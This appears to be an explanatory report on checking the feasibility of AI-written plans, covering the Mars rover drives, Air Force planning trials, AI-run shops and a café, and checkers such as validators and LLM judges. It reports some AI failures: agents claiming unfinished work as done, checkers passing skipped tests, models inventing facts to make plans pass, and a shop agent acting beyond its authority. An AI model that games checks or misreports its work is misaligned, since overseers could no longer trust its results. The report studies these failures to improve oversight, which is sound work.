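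Rewards can also change a plan without making it break any rules. Training rewarded the grid models more for serving valuable jobs than for serving many jobs. Jiang and colleagues ran the small Qwen model on ten cases before and after training. The share of high-priority jobs it served rose from 53% to 92%, while the share of low-priority jobs fell from 56% to 3%. The other two models, trained with the same reward, still served about two thirds of the low-priority jobs.

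Even a validator that works as intended leaves some things out. In the revisit problems, it accounts for the Earth's gravity and equatorial bulge but not for air drag, which slowly lowers a satellite's orbit. Claude succeeded by adjusting its orbital model until it matched the validator's, so its plan also ignores drag. A photograph planned at 29.99° when the limit is 30° passes the check but leaves almost no room for error. Running the finished plan through a second, independently written simulator with slightly different orbits and stricter limits would show whether the plan depends on such details.

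## Plans reviewed and used in real operations

Carrying out a plan, or having it reviewed by professionals in the field, can reveal problems that a second simulator can't because it leaves out the same factors as the first. Published cases of such use or review are much rarer than benchmark tasks, and most of the accounts come from the organisations that ran the projects.

### Two drives on Mars

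A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody can steer a rover as it drives. Engineers plan each drive in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and see the result only afterwards. A mistake can be permanent, as when NASA's Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove two routes whose waypoints came from Anthropic's Claude. It covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA.

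Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images, and according to JPL it also had data on the slope of the ground. It had to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and join ten-metre segments into a continuous route. It reviewed and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

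The engineers ran these commands through the rover's digital twin, which they use every day. The twin calculated more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software, predict the rover's position along the route and check for hazards.

The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made a few changes, which Anthropic calls minor. The rover had to pass through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Photographs taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. The engineers used these photographs to set the route through the corridor more precisely. Neither organisation mentions the simulation flagging the corridor. Because the correction relied on the extra photographs, it is weak evidence of how well Claude reasoned from the images it had.

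JPL and Anthropic describe the human role differently. JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery and data that the planners use. Anthropic writes that the planners edited the route and had photographs that the model lacked. JPL may be referring only to the first draft. Anthropic's version is more credible on this point, because the company had little reason to invent a correction to its own model's work.

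The rover's AutoNav software also helped choose the route. It maps the ground during a drive and picks a path between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the software evaluated on 10 December. The two successful drives therefore resulted from the combined work of Claude, the engineers, the simulation and AutoNav. Neither organisation reports what the simulation predicted for the unedited route, or how a human planner would have crossed the same ground. The engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend on route planning, but this is an estimate from two drives.

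AI-planned drives do not seem to have become routine. In October, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described the waypoints as chosen by planners on Earth. The rover had driven 45.22 km by then, and the two December drives made up about 1% of that distance. Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which could refer to the December work or something newer. The December drives appear to be the only AI-planned drives with published dates and distances.

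Claude planned the rover's route, but separate software schedules its activities. Perseverance has used this program, called On Board Planner, since October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Before that, the rover started each activity at a time set by the team on Earth. A fixed timetable has to leave room for activities that run long, and the rover sits idle when they don't. On Board Planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. It has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The program is conventional scheduling software, not a language model, and has a much longer record on Mars than Claude does.

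### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning tools, called DASH. The second trial covered choosing aircraft and weapons for a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. In the third trial, in September, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem for comparison. Both trials were simulated, so nobody flew the plans.

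| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| People's speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes |
| Tools' speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | under a minute |
| People's plans judged viable | not published | 48% |
| Tools' plans judged viable | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

Official and unofficial accounts of the second trial give different impressions. In an official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the tools' accuracy was "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that not all of the machine plans were completely viable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he describes the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's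 *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example from the same briefing: a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons when the sky was cloudy.

Both accounts can be true, because people also write plans that don't work. Accuracy "on par" with people is reassuring only if people's accuracy was high, and the Air Force didn't publish that figure for the second trial.

According to the release, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If that estimate is right, one fault caused more than two thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. A fault like this is easy to fix once someone finds it, but until then the tool keeps repeating it. Asking for more options doesn't help much if they all have the same fault, such as ignoring clouds.

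Speed also makes review harder. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. The general said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, but at that rate they could check only a small fraction of them.

The third trial's results look much better for the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave the 97% and 48% figures, which Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took account of fuel, time, risk and routes, so the trial covered the kinds of limit that cause trouble in scheduling benchmarks. The gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss as noise unless the number of plans was very small.

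The Air Force compared its best tool with people's overall performance, and it didn't publish an average for the tools. The best of several scores is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 93%. The Air Force also hasn't published how many plans it judged, who judged them or how it defined "viable and tactically valid".

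In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the trial deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents beforehand. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Experienced specialists using their usual systems might have done far better than 48%.

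The winning tool's developers, by contrast, had prepared the same documents for it. They had converted all the data into a consistent format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This is similar to giving a solver a finished formal model. In an actual emergency, someone would have to do that work before the tool could produce a plan in under a minute, and the published times don't appear to include it.

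The simulation also didn't fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley doesn't report how the closures and delays affected the scores. The 97% therefore can't show whether the developers had fixed the kind of error that the general described after the second trial.

It's also unclear how much these trials reveal about language models, because the Air Force hasn't identified the companies or said which tools used language models, and the best tool may have relied mainly on a conventional search program. Ohlund says language models may invent facts, particularly when they haven't learned military terms, but that the team saw no invented facts during the third trial. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that it can execute.

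### Shops run by AI agents

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent had to plan stock, cash and deliveries together, and mistakes could lose real money. Its instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, set several limits. The shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, it could store about 30 of each product, and Andon Labs staff would charge an hourly fee for physical work.

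The agent managed routine stock reasonably well, monitoring its inventory and reordering products that were running low. It did worse with money. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and its largest loss came from selling a batch for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

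The agent could sell one cube at a loss, but it couldn't keep doing so indefinitely on a fixed balance. Its most obviously infeasible plan was its promise on 1 April to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its instructions described it as a digital agent and assigned restocking to people, so a missing fact didn't cause this precondition violation. Anthropic couldn't establish what had triggered the episode.

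The second phase used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as this phase went on. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. A new rule also required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a product request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

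The experiment can't separate the effects of the newer models, tools and instructions, because Anthropic introduced them over the same period. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had learned nothing.

A second AI agent acting as chief executive was less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

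People still prevented some impossible plans. The agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper tried to hire a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ people. The agent had no access to a payment system, so a human had to be involved in every purchase.

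In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to public businesses. Its agents choose the products, set the prices and hire staff, while people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). A Gemini-based agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm that opened in April. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's early orders. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

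The agent was able to buy the eggs, but a precondition for the next step, cooking them, was not met, and by then the money was gone. Checking how the café could use the eggs would have caught the mistake, but checking each purchase against the available cash would not.

Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes ordered none, so the café had no sandwiches on some days, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. The agent did better at arranging utilities, permits and job advertisements.

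In May, AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left. Some of the spending may have been one-off opening costs, and many cafés run by people also lose money in their first weeks.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco started similarly, with an agent called Luna receiving $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that candles were one of the products it overbought. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports early revenue of only $2,000. Backlund, one of the founders, said that the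 agent could do each task individually but seemed to lack something more strategic. This resembles the scheduling benchmarks, where each step may be possible but the plan as a whole is unworkable.

Some of the agent's mistakes affected people outside the experiment. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. Mona also sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel its mistaken orders. Willison argues that an agent's operators should check any action that affects other people before the agent takes it. A benchmark that scores only the agent's own balance would not measure these effects on other people.

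### Which plans become public

These cases can't be combined into a failure rate because they became public for different reasons. NASA published two drives that had already passed simulation and expert review. The Air Force published its best tool's score. The café's baristas kept a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, but did not display the correct orders.

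Calculating a useful failure rate would require a record of every draft, including those that reviewers rejected or repaired. For the rover, this would mean publishing each AI-written route with the engineers' edits and the simulation results from before and after those edits. If human planners also drew routes over the same ground, reviewers could compare the two sets without knowing which routes the AI had written. For the café, a fair comparison would be a person managing a similar business with the same budget and staff.

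Even so, the engineers at JPL and the baristas in Stockholm recognised problems that nobody had listed for the model in advance, which benchmarks can't do. These cases also show how much a plan's success can depend on people who quietly correct it. For example, a barista who refuses to put eggs in a high-speed oven prevents an accident that a simulated café might not include.

### Research plans before and after execution

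One experiment that did include a comparison group, Si, Hashimoto and Yang's *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested what happened when people carried out research ideas written by a language model. In earlier work, experts had rated such ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, though slightly less feasible. The team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

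After execution, scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the human-written ones. The AI-written ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human-written ideas scored higher on many measures.

Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence than the drives or the shops, because the better researchers couldn't choose the better ideas. But with only 43 projects, the final ranking is less certain than the larger fall in the AI-written ideas' scores. The reviewers also judged the quality of the research, not whether each step was possible, so an idea could lose points even if the experiment ran exactly as planned, because the method didn't work.

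## Building feasibility checks into agent oversight

In the café and Mars cases, people caught some of the AI's mistakes before its plans were carried out. Developers can automate part of that work by adding a program to the agent's software to test each plan before anyone acts on it. People then handle the cases the program can't settle.

### From checking actions to checking plans

An early system from Google checked one action at a time. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, which controlled a robot in a real kitchen. If someone spills a drink and asks for help, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none. SayCan limits the model to skills that the robot has already learned, such as picking up a sponge, and scores each one:

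$$\text{score}(a) = p(a \text{ is a useful next step}) \times p(a \text{ succeeds in the current state}).$$

The language model estimates the probability that a skill would be useful. A separate network, trained with a reward of 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for each failure, estimates the probability that the skill would succeed. The robot multiplies the two and carries out the skill with the highest product. Suppose "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success because no sponge is in view. Its product is 0.06, so the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead, with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The robot repeats the calculation after each skill until "done" has the highest product. On 101 tasks, adding the probability of success nearly doubled the robot's performance.

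However, the score covers only the next action, so a van run this way could leave for customer B with enough charge to reach B and C but not to get home.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a complete plan and programs called critics test it. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes or the attempts run out. Hard critics test correctness, including timing and resource use, and a plan must pass all of them. VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess style and preferences.

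An expert approves the rules once for each kind of problem, and the user clarifies each request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repair loop because repeated prompting takes too much of a person's time, and the person may steer the model to the answer without noticing. Questioners did the same with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan validator VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, because a critic can reject bad plans but the model still has to come up with a good one. On travel planning, ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate to about six times the baseline, which was only 0.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the travel critics came from the benchmark's own list of constraints,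 which someone planning a real trip would not have.

Gemini 3.1 Pro now matches the best classical planners on many formal tasks, which undercuts the claim that language models can't plan. Even so, an outside check is justified because some plans still fail without warning.

### The procedure

For the delivery van, a complete procedure could look like this:

1. Turn the plan into actions that a program can check. "Do B and C in the afternoon" becomes three drives and two unloadings, each with a start time, a load and an energy use.
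2. List the constraints and the source of each one.
3. Test whether the goal is possible. A solver can do this, or sometimes a quick calculation of the least time, energy or money that any plan would need.
4. Check the whole plan before the van moves.
5. Return the broken constraint to the planner, with the numbers.
6. Allow a few repairs, and recheck the whole plan after each one.
7. If no plan passes, refuse or hand the problem to a person.
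8. During the day, check each action against the van's actual state, and keep a running ledger of charge, load and time.

The constraint list might begin as follows:

| Constraint | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 800 kg | vehicle papers |
| Battery | 60 kWh | latest capacity test |
| Charger | 11 kW | installer's record |
| Shift | 8 hours | driver's contract |
| Customer B's opening hours | unknown | nobody has asked |

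If a limit is in doubt, the dispatcher can use the source column to find where to check it. A document or a person needs to confirm any limit that the language model supplied itself, because the model may have guessed. Without the last row, a plan could pass every check and still send someone to a locked door.

Rechecking the whole plan matters because repairs can go in a cycle, as in the earlier van example, where each repair met one limit but violated the next. Feedback can be "try again", one error, or a list of all the errors, and Kambhampati and colleagues also allow critics that suggest a better plan. But if no plan can work, a list of the errors in one plan doesn't explain why.

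When a request is impossible, a solver can sometimes return a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together, as it does in the factory system that Vieira da Silva and colleagues built. For the van, such a set would be the three loads, the payload, the battery, the charger and the deadline. Relaxing any one of them far enough makes the delivery possible, so the dispatcher can see every option at once. In the factory system, the language model turned such conflicts into concrete proposals in three of four impossible cases. In another five cases, where conditions had changed, the system reached a working plan after users approved changes to the factory's data.

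An agent also needs a rule for when to ask for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes one used by a robot planner called KnowNo. The language model scores several possible next actions, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold, which its designers set using example instructions with known answers. Under certain statistical assumptions, the remaining set contains the right action with a probability the user chooses in advance. If one action remains, the robot does it. If several remain, it asks for help. This rule limits the risk of misunderstanding an instruction but not the risk that the robot's battery will run out.

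How much the repair loop helps depends heavily on the checker. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems on its first try. With a validator's feedback, that rose to 88. When GPT-4 judged its own plans instead, only 55 of the final plans were valid.

### When a language model writes the rules

A validator needs a formal model, but most requests arrive in ordinary language. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can write this formal model. The language model received the names of the actions, the objects, the starting situation and the goal, but had to infer the actions' preconditions and effects. It wrote PDDL files, corrected them using error reports, and passed them to a conventional planner. The researchers then ran each plan in a test environment with the true rules.

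With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems (89.6%). The same model solved 74.5% by writing plans directly and 45.3% with the better of two earlier translation methods. Each method ran only once per problem.

The failures are more informative for oversight. The planner found a plan in 104 cases, and nine of those plans (about 9%) failed under the true rules, although each was valid in the PDDL that the language model had written. A few of these failures may have come from converting the plan into the test environment's format, a step that failed for about 2% of correct plans. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed.

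Another language model read each plan without seeing the PDDL. It could notice, for example, that a robot was pulling a ring out from under another ring. Adding this critic raised the number of problems that ended in a working plan from 73 to 95, but it more than doubled the output tokens per problem, from about 15,100 to 32,800. Success on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fell from 85% to 75% with the critic.

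Correct syntax is a poor sign of a correct translation. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly small models on problems from 13 domains. Llama 3.1 8B wrote readable PDDL for 76.3% of the problems, but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those files. Training on examples raised the share solved to 80.1%. Up to five rounds of repair then raised it to just 80.7%, and added between 1.7 and 7.9 percentage points for the other models.

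One typical error was leaving out a road between two places, so that no truck could reach its destination. In response to the planner's report, the model added the road. That repair is correct only if the road exists. All 1,000 test problems had solutions, so the experiment couldn't show how often the model would respond to the same kind of report by adding a nonexistent road to make an impossible delivery work. An agent should therefore be free to correct its plan, but it should have to cite a source for any change to the facts or limits.

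Translating problems into a planning language can also make a capable model perform worse. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of hard Sokoban puzzles by itself and 20% when it wrote PDDL for a planner.

### How reliable are language models as judges?

Asking a language model to approve the plan avoids the translation, but in the 2023 experiment GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. Its approval carried almost no information about whether a plan was valid, since 41% of the 92 plans it accepted were invalid, compared with 45% of all 100 plans.

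Newer judges do much better. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts matched human labels on 92.2% of 720 agent responses when the model had a reference answer and on 80.8% when it didn't. The second figure is more relevant to oversight, because a new plan has no reference answer. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports similar agreement for web tasks, with the judge matching human labels on 41 of 50 single-step checks and 43 of 50 final results.

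Judges with high overall agreement can still miss failures that look like successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish agents that had finished a customer-service task from agents that only said they had. It used AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random true success above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No combination of the five judge models and several prompts exceeded 0.65, even with the full correct task description, and reasoning models did no better.

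Judges seem to mistake a convincing account for finished work. *OmniStepBench* (2026) lists 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the run didn't support. Most often, the agent had been stuck in a loop. A second language model identified these cases, so the exact count is uncertain. Judges are especially likely to make this error with plans, because before execution there is no record to check the account against.

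The verdicts are also noisy. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The measured success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points on a single task and by 6.8 on average.

Having the planner criticise itself isn't a safe substitute. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models that revised their own reasoning sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, although stronger models lost less accuracy. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a critic with no new information didn't help either.

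Language models are more useful for suggesting what to check. Kambhampati and colleagues used one to list the critics needed for travel planning, with light human supervision. A person still has to confirm each suggestion, because a model acting as a judge can also apply a constraint that doesn't hold, as GPT-5.4 did when it misgraded correct answers about errands.

### Checkers that language models write

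A language model can also write the checking program. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models do this for 222 agent tasks, such as changing a booking or repairing software. They ran each program on hidden solutions, some correct and some faulty. The programs rejected 79–96% of the faulty solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21–70% of the correct ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of faulty solutions and accepted 67.4% of correct ones.

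Most of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In one example, an agent had to process a credit-card request, and the rules allowed it to look up the customer's earlier disputes. The checker's list of permitted actions left out that lookup, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tested its checker only on solutions without the lookup and had never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

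With such a checker, every retry in a repair loop would fail, and the agent would wrongly report a possible goal as impossible. Developers can catch this by running the checker on a plan they know works, on several permitted variations, and on plans with deliberate faults. They can also delete or change one rule at a time. If no test result changes, the tests don't cover that rule.

Checkers from established benchmarks need the same treatment. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the benchmarks' checkers or answer keys. In 35 of those tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

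### Which checker for which fault

| Checker | Catches | Misses | Cost | Known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | any broken rule in its model | rules and facts missing from the model | writing the model, then usually seconds per plan | almost none within the model; 9 of 104 plans failed when a language model wrote it |
| Solver | goals that no plan can reach | the same gaps, and cases where it runs out of time | a model plus a search that can take hours | none within the model if it is sound and finishes |
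| Simulator | physical effects, such as extra energy use in the cold | conditions that nobody simulated | building it and comparing it with real outcomes | specific to each simulator |
| LLM judge | odd steps and unlisted constraints | failures that read like successes | one or more model calls per plan | GPT-4 accepted 84% of invalid plans; Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with people in 19% of cases |
| Human reviewer | wrong goals and constraints that nobody listed | single missing preconditions in a long plan | an expert's time | JPL and the Air Force published none |

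Samani and Atkeson stress that passing a simulator's check guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's errors against real outcomes. They also warn that language models with the same training or the same information make similar mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

It makes sense to start with the reliable check that takes the least effort. A validator can discard plans that would run the battery flat before an expert reviews them, so the expert can concentrate on the goal and the constraints.

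### What the error rates imply

Let $q$ be the share of plans that are infeasible, $c$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of good plans that it wrongly rejects. The infeasible share of accepted plans is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 30% of plans are infeasible, and a checker catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the feasible ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it accepts 30 of the 300 infeasible ones and 665 of the 700 feasible ones, so 4.3% of the accepted plans (30 of 695) are infeasible.

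That looks reassuring, but it assumes a mixture of good and bad plans. If the goal is impossible, every plan is bad, and each new try is another chance for the checker to miss the fault. With ten independent tries, the probability that a bad plan passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The next table shows how the number of tries affects the result with the same checker, assuming that one goal in ten is impossible and that each try at the other goals has a 70% chance of producing a feasible plan.

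| Tries allowed | Possible goals with an accepted plan | Impossible goals with an accepted plan | Infeasible share of all accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 41.0% | 8.5% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65.1% | 10.8% |

Allowing ten tries instead of three helps fewer than 3% of the achievable goals, but more than doubles the share of impossible goals for which a bad plan passes the checker. Three tries would be a sensible limit with a checker like this one.

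Checking whether a goal is possible before planning starts helps more than lowering the limit on tries. If a solver identifies 80% of the impossible goals and never rejects a possible one, the infeasible share after three tries falls from 7.2% to 4.9%, and the share after ten tries falls from 10.8% to 5.7%. That 5.7% is slightly lower than the share after a single try without the check.

A validator with a correct model accepts practically no bad plans, so extra tries only take more time. That is why a limit of 15 rounds was harmless with VAL in Blocksworld. Under the same limit, an LLM judge that misses a tenth of bad plans would approve a bad plan for 79% of impossible goals.

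In practice, tries are rarely independent. If the model keeps submitting the same plan and the checker keeps finding the same fault, ten tries are no riskier than one. But feedback can increase the risk, because the planner changes whatever the checker flagged and may end up with a plan whose only remaining fault is one the checker can't detect. A developer can estimate the real risk by running the complete planning and checking loop on goals that a solver has proved impossible and counting how many plans pass the checker.

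### Keeping a ledger during execution

Even a correct plan can become impossible during the day. Take the van's valid plan with the 22 kW charger, which uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre and ends with an empty battery. Suppose a headwind raises consumption to 0.27 kWh. The ledger at the depot would then look like this:

| Moment | Planned (kWh) | Actual (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving for customer A | 60.0 | 60.0 |
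| Back from A | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| After the planned 17.5 kWh of charging | 47.5 | 45.1 |
| Needed for B, C and the return | 47.5 | 51.3 |

The van now needs 23.7 kWh from the charger, which takes 65 minutes instead of 48, so it would get back about two minutes after the deadline. The dispatcher learns this while the van is still at the depot, and can ask for two minutes of overtime or move a delivery.

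A program that checks only the next action would miss the problem for hours. The battery holds enough to drive to B and then to C. At C, the van has 12.7 kWh left and needs 18.9 kWh to get home. The program would first detect the problem there, 70 km from the only charger.

Each check therefore has to cover the rest of the plan, or at least a safe way to stop. Samani and Atkeson make the same point about runtime monitors, programs that hand control to a simpler backup system when a limit is near. The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to prevent a violation. For the van, this means intervening before it leaves the depot.

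### What a passed check leaves open

A checker can test only the constraints it has. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that was correct on all 42 of its test cases, yet the system around it still made errors that a more accurate verifier wouldn't have fixed. The language model sometimes sent the verifier the wrong subproblem, didn't send it the final answer, or had it check a condition that the model had made up.

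Recording the source of every constraint and taking numbers from original documents instead of the model's account of them make such errors easier to find. The list can also grow with experience. Once the café's staff have explained that it has no stove, the system can check every later food order for whether the café has the equipment to cook it. The first mistake of each kind may still get through, so a new system should start with actions that people can reverse.

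Feasible plans can also be dangerous, as the household robot tests showed. Some hazards can go on the list as hard constraints, such as never leaving a knife within a child's reach. Others need a program that works out the consequences of the whole plan, as SIMMER's executor does for contaminated food. Safety should have a separate check and verdict, so that nobody assumes a feasible plan is safe.

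Checks take time and money, and whether they are worth it depends on what a failure costs. Let $L$ be the loss from carrying out an infeasible plan, $R$ the cost of wrongly rejecting a good one, and $k$ the cost of the check. The check pays if

$$q\,c\,L > k + (1-q)\,f\,R.$$

Suppose a stranded van costs $500 and a wrong rejection costs $10 of a dispatcher's time. If 30% of plans are infeasible, the checker described earlier is worth using at any price up to about $135 per plan. If only one plan in 1,000 is infeasible, the same checker loses money even when it's free, because its wrong rejections cost 50 cents per plan and preventing failures saves only 45 cents.

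A check can also add model calls without changing the results. In a small pilot described in *VReAct* (2026), an LLM judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, and the system continued without a plan. It got the same results as a version that never planned, but used 14.8 model calls per run instead of 11.8.

Developers can reduce overhead by checking reliable kinds of plan less often. Samani and Atkeson cite a Sudoku experiment in which a system was nearly as accurate when it adjusted how often it checked moves as when it checked every one. They advise always checking a random sample, since a system that stops checking won't detect when the planner gets worse. For a step that could injure someone or wreck the equipment, $L$ is so large that skipping the check rarely makes sense.

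People may also stop looking carefully once a program has approved a plan. With the checker above, 4.3% of the approved plans are infeasible. A reviewer who independently catches half of those reduces the share to 2.2%, but one who always agrees with the program only delays the plans.

Replacing the word "passed" with a short list of what was and wasn't checked should help. For the van, it could read "payload, battery and deadline checked; loading time and opening hours not checked", which shows the reviewer what still needs checking. Managers can also add plans they know are bad to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch few of them, the organisation shouldn't treat human review as a safeguard.

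### Official guidance for industrial control

Government agencies have addressed these problems for operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

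The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They consider the models useful mainly for business planning, using data exported from the control network. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Several of their other requests match steps in the procedure above. They ask operators to define safe operating limits, log the AI's inputs and outputs, test new systems away from live equipment first, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. To guard against over-reliance, they also ask that staff keep practising manual operation and learn to verify the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses.

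CISA and its partners also ask operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. If only 1% of plans are infeasible, the checker from the earlier example correctly rejects 9 out of every 1,000 plans and wrongly rejects about 50. About 85% of its alarms are then false, so operators may start to ignore them.

The guidance is voluntary. It covers AI in industrial control generally, so it doesn't explain how to check whether a plan is feasible, and it leaves each operator to decide which error rates are acceptable.
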